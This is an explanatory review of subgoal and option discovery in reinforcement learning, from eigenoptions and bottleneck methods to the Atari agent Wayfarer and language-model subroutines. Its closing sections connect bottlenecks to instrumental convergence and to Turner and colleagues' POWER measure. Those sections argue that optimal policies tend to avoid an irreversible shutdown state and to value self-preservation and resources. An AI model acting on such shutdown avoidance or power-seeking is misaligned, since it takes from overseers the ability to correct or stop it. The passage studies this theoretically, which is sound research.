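The subgoals people named were also only loosely related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, the participant's route was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for a random choice among those routes. The instructions also told participants that setting subgoals might help. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which subgoals people name than about how much they plan with them.

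### Choosing the best options is hard

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) measured planning time by the number of sweeps value iteration needs. They considered point options, which start in one state and end in one state. In the seven-state world with the goal at R3, value iteration needs four sweeps with single moves alone. Adding an option from the door to R3 reduces this to three, and adding one from L3 to R3 instead reduces it to two. With the L3 option, L3 has its correct value after the first sweep, and L1, L2 and D have theirs after the second. No other single point option does as well, so the best one starts next to the door.

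Finding the smallest set of options that lets planning finish within a given number of sweeps is NP-hard, as is finding the set of a given size that lets it finish in the fewest sweeps. This means no efficient algorithm can solve every case of either problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Once an option gives one state its correct value, the states a few moves away get theirs a few sweeps later, so each option covers a neighbourhood. Choosing options then means covering every state with as few neighbourhoods as possible, which is an NP-hard problem called set cover. Adding the best option one at a time can miss the best set. In a six-state example from the paper, the best single option starts in a state where neither of the best two options starts. The problem is still NP-hard when the aim is to reduce the average number of sweeps over many tasks.

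Jinnai and colleagues give algorithms that find approximate answers, but these take more computation than solving the original task, so they are mainly useful for checking simpler methods. In a four-room grid, the best options started close to the four states with the highest betweenness. Options that ran from those states to the goal did nearly as well as the best possible options, especially when there were only one or two.

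This comparison favored betweenness. For each number of options, the test used the best subset of the four states. It also gave value iteration accurate models of the options without counting the work of learning them, and a model of the route from a doorway to the goal already contains much of the solution. The result supports the claim that a shortcut saves the most sweeps at doorways, but it doesn't show that finding and learning the shortcut saves work overall.

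### When an extra option slows a search

Each option gives the planner something else to try, which is the same drawback that led Iba to filter his macros. Suppose a planner has four actions and the goal is ten steps away. It tries every sequence up to the length of the solution and doesn't check whether two sequences lead to the same state. There are 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, sequences of ten actions.

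Now add an option that replaces five of the steps. The solution takes six choices, the option and five single moves, and the planner has five alternatives at each one. It has 5⁶ sequences to try, or 15,625, which is 67 times fewer. But if the option doesn't help, the planner still needs ten choices with five alternatives each, and 5¹⁰ is about 9.8 million. If the option helps in a fraction p of tasks, the average is the same as without it when

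p × 15,625 + (1 − p) × 9,765,625 = 1,048,576

This gives p ≈ 0.89, so the option must help in about 89 percent of tasks to break even. A short option can slow the search even if every task can use it. One that replaced only two steps would leave nine choices, and 5⁹ is about 1.95 million sequences. Having too many options also slows the search. If the planner had seven options and exactly one of them replaced five steps in each task, it would have 11⁶ sequences to try, or about 1.77 million.

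A doorway option doesn't meet the 89 percent requirement in a world with two large rooms of equal size, because only about half the trips between random starts and goals cross the door. But this kind of search is a bad case for options because it repeats so much work. An open grid has only 221 cells within ten steps of the start. A planner that remembers which cells it has reached tries four moves in each, and an unhelpful option adds a fifth, so the work grows by at most 25 percent. Limiting where the option can start reduces the extra work further.

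*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) examines a similar effect for agents that explore at random using macro-actions, which are fixed sequences of moves. If most sequences solve some task, and each task is weighted by how likely a random sequence is to solve it, then adding macro-actions always makes exploration harder. This is because, as in the search example, a random sequence of ten moves contains a particular five-move sequence less than 0.6 percent of the time, far below the 89 percent needed to break even. Options are worthwhile only when solutions to different tasks share parts.

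An agent's past tasks may also be a poor guide to its future ones. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov and colleagues report experiments in which the tasks and rewards people had encountered biased how they divided up an environment. The bias helped them on some new tasks and hurt them on others.

### Options that slow exploration

Machado and colleagues measured exploration by diffusion time, the average number of steps an agent moving at random takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another. When options are available, the agent chooses at random among single moves and options, and follows an option until it ends.

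In the seven-state world, the diffusion time with single moves is 14.7 steps. Adding a go-to-the-door option that can start in either room lowers it to 11.4 steps, if we count a trip as complete as soon as the agent enters its destination, even partway through an option. The average trip from L1 to R3 shortens from 26.7 steps to 20.2, but the average trip from R2 to R3 lengthens from 5.3 steps to 11, because the option often takes the agent away to the door.

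The same effect explains why doorway options made a random walk slower overall in the larger four-room grid. A corner there may be several steps from the nearest doorway, and any doorway option the agent picks on the way undoes its progress. If the agent picks at random from four single moves and two doorway options, the chance of making five single moves in a row is (4/6)⁵, or about 13 percent, and the chance of making ten in a row is less than 2 percent.

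The first few eigenoptions also increased the diffusion time. Machado and colleagues added eigenoptions in order, starting with the smoothest eigenvector, and the diffusion time fell well below that of single moves only after they had added enough. The later options have different lengths and end in different parts of the rooms, so the agent spends less time on a few long routes.

A similar pattern appeared when the agent had to learn a task. It started in the bottom left corner and received a reward for reaching the top right. It chose at random among single moves and options while it learned which single moves were best. Eigenoptions usually improved its final performance, except when it had only a few of them, and it did best with 64. Because the agent explored at random, it couldn't learn to avoid an unhelpful option. Such options might do less harm to an agent that learns which options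 to choose.

These results help explain why Solway and colleagues' corner options did so badly. The early eigenoptions in the four-room grid also take the agent deep into a room, and they too slow it down when no other options balance them.

### Why planning and exploration need different options

Value iteration keeps only the best result for each state, so an unhelpful option adds one comparison without changing the value. The planner therefore benefits from a few long options in places that many shortest paths go through, such as doorways.

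An agent that explores at random can't compare options because it doesn't yet know where the reward is. Each option it picks moves it many steps and changes where it spends its time. It needs options that can start from most states, vary in length, and lead to different places, including corners that no shortest path goes through. Options that make planning faster can therefore make exploration slower, as the doorway options did.

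In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) tested how much doorway options help an agent that is learning a task. Their agents started in the top left room of a four-room grid and had to reach a goal near the bottom right corner. After 20 attempts, they gave one agent the four doorways as subgoals and trained an option for each by experience replay. A second agent got no options and used the same number of replay updates to learn the task directly.

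Both agents improved much faster than one that used ordinary Q-learning, and they improved by the same amount. In McGovern and Barto's controls, replay over the whole grid helped less than the option. Jong and colleagues found no advantage for options, even though they supplied the correct doorways. They conclude that earlier experiments on finding subgoals may have measured the benefit of replay instead. They tested only one task, so their results don't show how useful the options would be on later ones.

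In a second experiment, the agent learned the four doorway options at the same time as the task, without replay, and did much worse than ordinary Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute this to the options' effect on early exploration rather than to their still-changing policies. Until the agent finds the goal, it has no reason to prefer any action, so it chooses at random. If all four options can start almost anywhere, as in the first experiment, half of those choices send it to a doorway, but the goal is in a corner.

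Brunskill and Li's *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives the first formal analysis of how options affect sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs in order to learn. They calculate how much experience options can save an agent that faces one task after another, and use this to design a discovery algorithm that aims to minimise the experience needed over all the tasks. This objective includes the benefit of reusing an option, which a test on a single task can't measure.

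Options can also make solutions easier to find but harder to learn from. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* proves that this happens in some environments, and it suggests that options are generally better suited to helping with exploration. Machado and colleagues' results show that the benefit to exploration depends on which options the agent has, and how many.

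## Do these methods work outside small mazes?

Most of the experiments so far used environments small enough to store a table entry for every state. Atari 2600 games are a common larger test. The agent sees only images of the screen, and in a game such as *Montezuma's Revenge* it must make dozens of well-chosen moves before earning its first reward. Laplacian methods now work on some of these games because a neural network can estimate the eigenvectors from images without building the graph.

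### What breaks at scale

In a grid, an agent returns to the same cell many times, so it can count its visits or store a height for the cell. In a video game, it may never see exactly the same image twice, because a timer, a score or an enemy has changed. A table would need a new entry for every image, and nothing stored for one image would help the agent with the next.

The graph causes a similar problem. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, point out that the time needed to compute the Laplacian's eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of states. A world with a million states would take a trillion times as long as a grid with 100 cells.

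The agent also has data only from places it has visited. According to Klissarov and colleagues, most methods for estimating the eigenvectors with a neural network assume that the agent can sample evenly from all states. Earlier tests met this assumption by starting each attempt at a random place on the map, which gave the agent the coverage that its options were supposed to provide. The network in those tests also received the agent's coordinates instead of an image.

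The original eigenoption stops where no move leads to a positive total reward. This rule requires accurate value estimates, but a neural network's estimates contain errors.

### How a network learns eigenvectors from images

The network takes an image and outputs a few numbers, each estimating the image's value in one eigenvector. Because the network can do this for any image, researchers call each output an estimated eigenfunction. An eigenfunction is the equivalent of an eigenvector when there are too many states to list.

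Each move the agent makes samples an edge in the graph, so the differences between the network's outputs for images close together in time give an estimate of an eigenvector's roughness. Training the network to make these differences small gives smooth outputs without the matrix.

Giving every image a height of zero would be perfectly smooth, so the training adds two constraints. The square of each output must average 1, and the product of any two different outputs must average 0. The second constraint keeps the outputs distinct, because two copies of the same eigenfunction would have an average product of 1.

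These constraints still don't separate the eigenvectors from mixtures of them. In the seven-state world, the left–right vector has a roughness of 0.268 and the door vector 1.586, which add up to 1.854. If we scale the two vectors to the same length and use their sum and difference as the outputs instead, each mixture has a roughness of 0.927. The total is again 1.854, so training a network to minimise the total doesn't favour the eigenvectors over the mixtures.

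Klissarov and Machado minimized an objective that breaks this tie by giving earlier outputs more weight. With weights of 2 and 1, its value is 2 × 0.268 + 1.586 = 2.122 for the true eigenvectors and 3 × 0.927 = 2.781 for the mixtures.

The augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), which Gomez, Bowling and Machado developed later, breaks the tie differently. It has three terms:

- The smoothness term is the sum of the roughness of all the outputs.
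- The multiplier term takes the error in each constraint and multiplies it by a number that training adjusts until the error disappears.
- The penalty term adds a multiple of each squared error, which pushes the outputs back when they drift from the constraints.

When two outputs overlap, ALLO changes only the later one. The first output therefore becomes the smoothest function, which is flat. Each later output becomes the smoothest function that doesn't overlap with the ones before it, so the outputs converge to the eigenfunctions in order. Klissarov and colleagues add that the final multipliers are proportional to the eigenvalues, so training also estimates how smooth each eigenfunction is.

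### The first results from pixels

Klissarov and Machado's algorithm, deep covering eigenoptions, learns the eigenfunctions, the options and the task at the same time, starting from random networks. They replaced the stopping rule with a fixed 1 in 10 chance of stopping at each step, so an option lasts ten steps on average. The agent normally takes the single move it values most highly. When it explores, it sometimes picks an option at random and follows it until the option ends.

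They compared it with several established exploration methods, in mazes that the agent saw as images and on a small Rubik's cube. The method did at least as well as one that rewards the agent for visiting rare states, even though they gave the rival method exact visit counts. The advantage was largest in the maze. On the cube, the standard learning network failed with every exploration method, so they used a table to learn the task and a neural network only for the eigenfunctions.

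In another experiment, agents learned in a grid of nine rooms, and then the start and goal moved without warning. In a harder version, most of the hallways also closed. The agent with options recovered much faster than the others in both versions, even though closing the hallways changed the graph from which it had learned its options.

In a maze where the agent had to fetch a key, the smoothest non-constant eigenfunction led to the key and then back across the maze. Picking up the key changes every later image, so the agent's experience splits into two parts, before and after, joined only by that event. The pickup is therefore a bottleneck in the task rather than a location in the maze, and the algorithm found it without comparing successful and failed attempts.

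Klissarov and Machado's agent scored 2,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge* within a few million steps. Random network distillation, a method that rewards an agent for seeing images its networks can't yet predict, passed that score after 200 million steps of a 2-billion-step run. Klissarov and Machado lacked the resources to run their agent that long. It also used options only to explore, and never learned which options were worth choosing.

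### How Wayfarer works

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, fill that gap with an agent called Wayfarer. Its three neural networks learn together from one store of recorded experience.

The representation network estimates six eigenfunctions with ALLO, comparing images that are ten decisions apart on average. Lintunen and Machado keep the weight of the penalty term fixed and compress large outputs, because an unfamiliar image can produce extreme values that destabilise training.

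The skill network turns the eigenfunctions into options. It skips the first, which has the same value in every state, and trains two options for each of the other five, ten in total. One option in each pair earns pseudo-reward for increasing the eigenfunction's value, and the other for decreasing it. Each option learns from all the recorded experience, including moves the agent made while following another policy.

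The main network learns from the game's score. It estimates a value for each of the 18 joystick actions and each of the ten options, then picks the one with the highest estimate. Random noise in the estimates encourages exploration. If the network picks an option, that option controls the joystick until it ends, which happens with probability 0.2 at each decision, so an option lasts five decisions on average, or about a third of a second of play.

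The options change as the representation improves, so an option that led to a reward earlier in training may now lead elsewhere. Wayfarer therefore records both the choice of an option and the actions that follow. If an option runs for five decisions, the first is recorded as the choice of that option and the other four as joystick actions. The main network learns the value of choosing the option and also learns from its actions, so useful behaviour can survive after the option has changed.

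### Ignoring what the agent can't control

Slow changes in an image can come from things the agent doesn't control. In *Freeway*, the player crosses a road full of cars and can move only up or down. When Lintunen and Machado trained the representation on the images alone, its smoothest non-constant eigenfunction tracked the two slowest cars. An option built from it would receive pseudo-reward as the cars moved, whatever the agent did.

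Wayfarer reduces this problem by training the representation network on a second task, inverse dynamics. Given two images from the same attempt, the network predicts which action the agent took just after the first one. The player's position helps with this prediction, while the cars' positions don't. Both tasks use the same layers, so training pushes those layers to keep information about what the agent controls. With this addition, the smoothest eigenfunction in *Freeway* tracked the player's height on the screen.

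The main network has its own layers and still sees the cars, which it needs for crossing safely.

### Results on ten hard Atari games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known as the challenging set. Badia and colleagues selected these games in 2020 while developing Agent57, a system that outperformed the human benchmark on Atari. They chose games where progress had been slow because rewards are hard to find or arrive long after the actions that earned them. The claim for Wayfarer is narrower than the one for Agent57 and concerns agents that learn from a single copy of the game.

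Each run lasted 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, with the same settings for every game. The table shows the median score over the runs, taken from the last tenth of training. Rainbow and IQN are established agents that, like Wayfarer, learn from a single copy of the game, and Wayfarer reuses many of their components. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game, trains inside it, and collects data from several copies at once.

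| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
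| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

Wayfarer had the highest median score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, three games in which Rainbow scored almost nothing. Its lead over DreamerV3 in *Private Eye* was very small. In *Beam Rider*, Wayfarer scored less than a third as much as Rainbow, and in *Skiing* it did worse than a random agent, which scores about −17,100.

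To combine scores across games, Lintunen and Machado rescaled each one so that random play counts as 0 and the human score as 1. Wayfarer's median over the games was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. *Skiing* counts as about −1 on this scale, and without it the mean would be about 0.71. Overall, Wayfarer did better than Rainbow and IQN and about as well as DreamerV3.

The comparison with Rainbow and IQN isn't exact, because their scores come from an existing collection of results obtained with easier settings. Those agents had fewer actions to choose from and received a signal when they lost a life. Wayfarer also had to play with a joystick that sometimes repeated its previous action. The comparison therefore probably understates Wayfarer's lead.

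### How much of the gain comes from the options?

Wayfarer differs from the older agents in more than its options, so Lintunen and Machado also tested it with its parts removed one at a time. These tests were shorter, with three runs of 100 million frames per game.

Adding options made the agent's combined score 2.51 times higher by the median and 1.21 times higher by the mean. The gap suggests that the options helped a lot in some games and little in others. Removing inverse dynamics lowered the score.

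Another version used options only for random exploration, as Klissarov and Machado's agent did. It was still competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Lintunen and Machado take this as evidence that learning the options' values helps with credit assignment, but this version also explored differently from the full agent. When they compared two versions that explored the same way, learning the options' values improved the combined score only slightly.

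None of these tests compared the Laplacian options with arbitrary ones of the same length. In Şimşek and Barto's experiments, random subgoals sometimes helped too, so this control would show how much the eigenfunctions matter. The agent without options also didn't get the extra training updates that Wayfarer uses for its skill network. When Jong and colleagues made the equivalent comparison in a maze, the doorway options lost their advantage.

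Wayfarer has only ten options, while Machado and colleagues' agent in the four-room maze did best with 64 and explored more slowly with very few. But their agent chose its options at random, whereas Wayfarer can learn to ignore the ones that don't help. Wayfarer's options are also short, so a bad choice wastes little time.

### What the options do

To see what each option had learned, Lintunen and Machado let it run without stopping. In *Private Eye*, where the player is a detective, one option travelled through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. After 6 percent of training, it could already reach a gun that the detective needs for the case. An agent choosing single actions would have to make about 600 correct decisions in a row to get there.

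During normal play, an option has a 0.2 chance of stopping at each decision, so only about two uses in 100,000 last 50 decisions or more. To get the behaviour of such a long run, the main network has to choose the same option repeatedly. Options still reduce the number of choices. The first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* takes about 70 single actions to reach, or about 14 options of average length.

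An agent can learn useful options and still score poorly. In *Pitfall!*, the agent learned options that crossed a deadly puddle, jumped over holes and travelled underground, but its score never rose above zero. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has done better while learning from a single copy of the game.

They also tested whether the options work in rooms the agent had never visited. They took a copy of the agent from 0.4 percent of the way through training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, when it had visited only the first room, and placed it in other rooms without further training. One option moved right and climbed down ladders, as it had in the first room. Another moved left using ropes, and in a new room it used a pole that looked like a rope. Both avoided the skulls that kill the player.

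This is encouraging, because a table-based method could do nothing in a room it had not visited. But Lintunen and Machado describe it as anecdotal evidence. They selected two of the ten options, and the rooms have similar ladders, ropes and skulls. They did not measure whether the options improved the score in the new rooms.

The eigenfunctions in *Montezuma's Revenge* respond strongly to keys, doors, skulls and laser gates. The player's situation changes abruptly at these points, so they resemble the bottlenecks that other methods look for.

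### Options at the edge, single actions in familiar rooms

Lintunen and Machado also measured how often the main network assigned its highest value to an option rather than a single action. They did this at regular points in one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the stored images from each room. Choosing uniformly at random would select an option 10 times in 28, or about 36 percent of the time.

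The network strongly preferred options soon after the agent had discovered a room, then shifted to single actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado's explanation is that options provide a rough route into a new room, and the main network then learns a more precise route from the moves the options made. An option that changes direction at most once every few frames is poorly suited to jumping over a skull, so single actions should work better once the agent has learned their values. This pattern comes from one run of one game, but it suggests that options serve mainly as a temporary aid, which bears on whether an agent comes to value them for themselves.

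Wayfarer's progress also tends to stall in games that need continual exploration. Lintunen and Machado suspect that its networks adapt more slowly as their weights grow. When they prevented this, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose above 7,000.

### Language-model agents that reuse common steps

Researchers have also begun comparing successful attempts by language-model agents, which solve tasks by writing text and calling tools such as a file reader or search engine. These attempts are already sequences of readable steps, so a program can look for recurring steps without needing a map or a measure of distance.

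In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a method called ARISE. The agent first attempts a set of training problems, and ARISE keeps only the attempts with correct answers. A language model gives each step a short label, such as "verify alibi consistency", and merges similar labels into five to ten categories. ARISE drops categories with fewer than three examples, then writes instructions for a reusable subroutine for each of the most common ones, up to five in the main tests. When the agent requests a subroutine, a separate call to the language model carries it out.

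They tested this on murder mysteries, two other kinds of story puzzle, basketball trading rules and meeting schedules. Average accuracy on new problems rose from 38.8 to 67.4 percent with the model DeepSeek-V3, and from 68.2 to 77.7 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the original agents did worse than the same models reasoning through each problem in a single response. Compared with that simpler approach, the gains were smaller, at 17.8 and 8.4 points.

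Both the content of the subroutines and the way the agent used them mattered. When Lei and colleagues replaced the instructions with a generic one, accuracy with Gemini fell to about the level of the original agent. When they placed the original instructions in the agent's working text instead of running them in a separate call, accuracy was 66.1 percent. These tests don't show that frequency is the best way to choose subroutines, because they varied the content and format but kept the same selection rule.

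As Lei and colleagues describe it, ARISE counts a step every time it occurs, even when it repeats within one attempt. McGovern and Barto avoided this in their mazes by counting each state once per attempt. ARISE also needs successes to learn from, which is the main weakness of diverse density. On a trip-planning task, the original agent succeeded only twice, and accuracy stayed near zero with the subroutines.

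*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looks for common sequences of tool calls in successful attempts. It records each call by the tool's name and the kinds of input it takes, so opening one file counts as the same step as opening another. The program then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of adjacent steps into one. If "list the directory, read a file" is the most common pair, it becomes a single step, which a later round can join to "extract the answer". The program limits the number of rounds and the length of each sequence, because looser limits produced many overlapping candidates.

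The agent must then learn when to use these sequences, which is the same problem that unhelpful options cause for a planner. In the situations Li and colleagues examined, the joined sequence worked better 37 percent of the time and the single tool worked better 21 percent of the time. During training they therefore go back to a point where the agent could have chosen either one, try the alternative, and reward the agent according to which worked better. They report higher task success and more efficient decisions than other methods on several benchmarks, and find that the gain doesn't come simply from using the sequences more often.

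Recurrence alone doesn't guarantee useful skills. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes an attempt to build a skill library from recordings of people using computers. The method cuts the recordings where the actions change sharply and looks for sequences that many people repeat. When predicting which skills a task needed, several trained versions of a language model did worse than a baseline that relies on the most common skill.

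### Why the Laplacian methods scaled first

The Laplacian methods have an advantage in how they use data because roughness is a sum over single moves, which lets a network learn from pairs of nearby images in any order. Betweenness depends on the shortest paths between all pairs of states, and a single move gives little information about which paths are shortest. Diverse density needs successful attempts, but agents that explore with single actions often never score in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

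Klissarov and colleagues conclude that most bottleneck methods struggle in large or continuous worlds because they need an explicit graph. Their review of these methods lists no result for diverse density or betweenness comparable to Wayfarer's. The nearest success-based results come from the language-model agents, but they don't directly test diverse density, because the language model can already read and label the steps and solves many of the training problems before it has any subroutines.

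Scaling up has also left the Laplacian methods with a less complete set of directions. Wayfarer uses five per game, and *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* notes that current estimators work best with a small number. With so few, an agent could miss options that matter at shorter distances.

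## Are the subgoals these algorithms find useful for almost any goal?

The subgoals in the earlier sections help with several tasks in one environment, while convergent instrumental subgoals are supposed to help with almost any final goal. If reaching a doorway is a small example of a convergent instrumental subgoal, then bottleneck methods already find some of these subgoals automatically.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

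An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as a traveller wants a ticket to take a train. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would share some instrumental goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of this instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. Bostrom argued that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

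Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists the five that Bostrom identifies:

- self-preservation, because an agent that survives is more likely to achieve its goal
- goal-preservation, because an agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the old one
- cognitive enhancement, or becoming better at reasoning
- technological advancement
- resource acquisition

These subgoals are useful even to an agent with a very odd goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π still has a use for more physical resources.

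### POWER: a measure of the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it for each state of an MDP with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here, the reward function R gives the agent a reward for every step it spends in a state, and the task never ends. V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

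The measure depends on which reward functions go into the average. A common choice draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The best of k such rewards is k/(k + 1) on average. If the agent can never leave a state, it gets only that state's reward, so the state has a POWER of 1/2.

The main theorem of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state or loop of states where it ends up. Suppose it could end up in either of two groups of states, and swapping the labels on states can turn the smaller group into part of the larger one. Then ending up in the larger group is optimal for most reward functions.

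"Most" here refers to the possible ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. For any reward function, among the reassignments that make it optimal to end up in one group and not the other, at least half favour the larger group. The theorem needs no assumption about which goals are common, but it counts every reassignment equally, including ones that no designer would choose.

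### Why a doorway looks like a convergent means

Turner and colleagues mention bottleneck methods once, in their review of related work. They credit Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, who developed Q-Cut, with finding and navigating towards "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". They don't argue for this description, but there are some reasons to accept it.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" calls an action convergently instrumental if it helps to achieve a range of objectives. Betweenness measures something similar for a state when its path weights reflect a distribution over reward functions, as Şimşek and Barto allow. POWER averages over the same kind of distribution.

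The description fits Q-Cut less directly, because Q-Cut separates one source from one target and never averages over goals. But it accepts a cut only if there are enough states on both sides. Each of those states is a possible goal, so the bottleneck probably lies on the way to many places besides the target.

The number of goals a doorway helps with depends on where the agent starts. In the seven-state world, an agent that starts at L1 has six possible goals, and it must go through the door to reach three of them. It must go through L3 to reach those three and the door itself, four in all. If the agent starts at D, the door doesn't help because the agent is already there. A subgoal that helps with half of the possible goals is useful, but the things on Bostrom's list are supposed to help with nearly any goal.

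### Why the door gives little POWER

POWER measures how well an agent can do starting from a state, and betweenness measures how often agents pass through that state on the way to other states. The two measures give different results in the seven-state world because every move is reversible.

Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 per step, so L1 and R3, which are four steps apart, can differ by at most 0.4. With γ = 0.99, they can differ by at most 0.04. An agent that cares about the distant future loses little by starting in the wrong room, since it can walk to the other one.

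At the opposite extreme, as γ approaches 0, only the reward on the next step matters. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform and the agent can't stay where it is. L3 and R1 each have three neighbours, so their POWER is 3/4. The door has the highest betweenness but only two neighbours, so its POWER is 2/3, which ties with a state at the back of a room for the lowest.

The door can do better between these extremes under a different distribution of goals. Suppose each reward function gives 1 for a single goal state and 0 everywhere else, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and the agent can stay put once it arrives. A goal d moves away then contributes γ^(d−1) to the average, and the starting state contributes 1 if it is the goal. D has two neighbours and four states at distance two, so its POWER is (3 + 4γ)/7. For L3 it is (4 + γ + 2γ²)/7. The door has higher POWER than L3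 when γ is between 0.5 and 1.

| Measure | L1, L2, R2, R3 | L3, R1 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards, γ near 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| POWER, one random goal, γ = 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| POWER, one random goal, γ = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Average distance to the other states | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.67 |

The door scores highest in the fourth row because it is close to every other state, which isn't true of all bottlenecks. Suppose a corridor of five cells joins two rooms of ten states each, and every state in a room is connected to every other state in that room. The middle cell of the corridor has the highest betweenness, at 144, compared with 135 for the state in each room where the corridor begins. But with one random goal and γ = 0.8, the middle cell's POWER is 0.60, compared with 0.64 for those two states. About half of the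 shortest paths go through the middle cell, but its POWER is lower because it is several steps from either room, where most of the possible goals are.

Bostrom speaks of means that increase the chance of achieving a goal, but in the seven-state world an agent can reach any goal from any state with certainty. Visiting the door changes only how long the trip takes, unless there is a deadline. With two moves left, an agent at the door can still reach every state, while an agent at L1 can reach only L2, L3 and the door. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and in this example that account can determine whether the door counts as a useful subgoal.

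The main theorem also doesn't show that doorways are useful for most goals, because it concerns the states where agents end up, and a doorway is a state they pass through. Turner and colleagues similarly note that their results imply a robot maximising average reward will usually not stay in the centre of a room for ever, but it may well cross the centre on its way somewhere else.

### A locked door and a key

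A change that is hard or impossible to undo can make a much larger difference to POWER than a step towards the door. Suppose the door is locked and a key lies at L1. The agent can pick up the key with one extra action and then keeps it for good. The world now has ten states, three without the key and seven with it.

Picking up the key is a bottleneck, but whether betweenness selects it depends on the tasks. If every attempt begins without the key and is equally likely to end in any of the other nine states, there are 27 possible trips. The state "at L1 with the key" is an intermediate state on 18 of them, compared with 14 for L1 without the key, 12 for L3 with the key and nine for the door. "At L1 with the key" is the only local maximum, so an agent using betweenness would choose picking up the key as its subgoal.

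Picking up the key is no longer a local maximum if we give equal weight to trips that begin with the key already in hand. L3 with the key then scores 28 and the door 27, while "at L1 with the key" stays at 18. A method that weights all trips equally can miss the key because most possible trips in the full map start after the agent has it.

The key also increases POWER when the goals are locations. With one random location as the goal and γ = 0.9, L3 has a POWER of 0.93 when the agent holds the key and 0.80 when it must first go back for it. That gain is about ten times the amount by which the door's POWER exceeds L3's in the open world. If someone permanently removes the key, the agent can reach only three of the seven locations and its POWER falls to 0.43. The key fits Bostrom's wording better than the open door does, because losing it reduces the chance of success rather than only delaying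 success.

The result reverses if some of the agent's possible goals involve not having the key. Suppose each of the ten states has an independent uniform reward and γ approaches 1. An agent that hasn't picked up the key can still reach all ten states, so its POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91. Once it picks up a key it can't drop, it can reach only seven, and its POWER is 7/8, or about 0.88. Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, since a broken vase can't be unbroken. The key counts as a convergent means only if we assume that few goals depend on being without it, which is reasonable for keys but doesn't follow from POWER.

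Şimşek and Barto's Playroom environment has a similar dependency. The agent can press the music button successfully only when the light is on, so turning on the light is like getting a key. The betweenness subgoals include states from which the agent can turn on the light. Taxi also has this kind of dependency, because the taxi can't make a delivery without a passenger.

These methods work less well for resources that an agent can hold in varying amounts. Suppose an agent can gain or spend coins one at a time and hold up to ten. The states form a corridor from no coins to ten, and betweenness peaks in the middle, so a betweenness method would propose holding five coins. Eigenoptions do better because they lead to the ends of the corridor. One option would collect all ten coins, although the opposite option would spend them all.

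### A state with no way out

Self-preservation is the first item on Bostrom's list and the one that Turner and colleagues' results support most clearly. Suppose we add a shutdown state to the seven-state world, which the agent can enter from L2 but never leave. If the agent can stay put in any state, rewards are independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. The other seven states each have a POWER of 8/9, because the agent can reach all eight states from any of them. Shutdown is the best final state for only one in eight reward functions.

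This holds well beyond the toy world. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *Pac-Man*. In their example, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions leave thousands of final situations within reach. Going left is therefore not optimal for most possible reward functions for the game, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's usual score.

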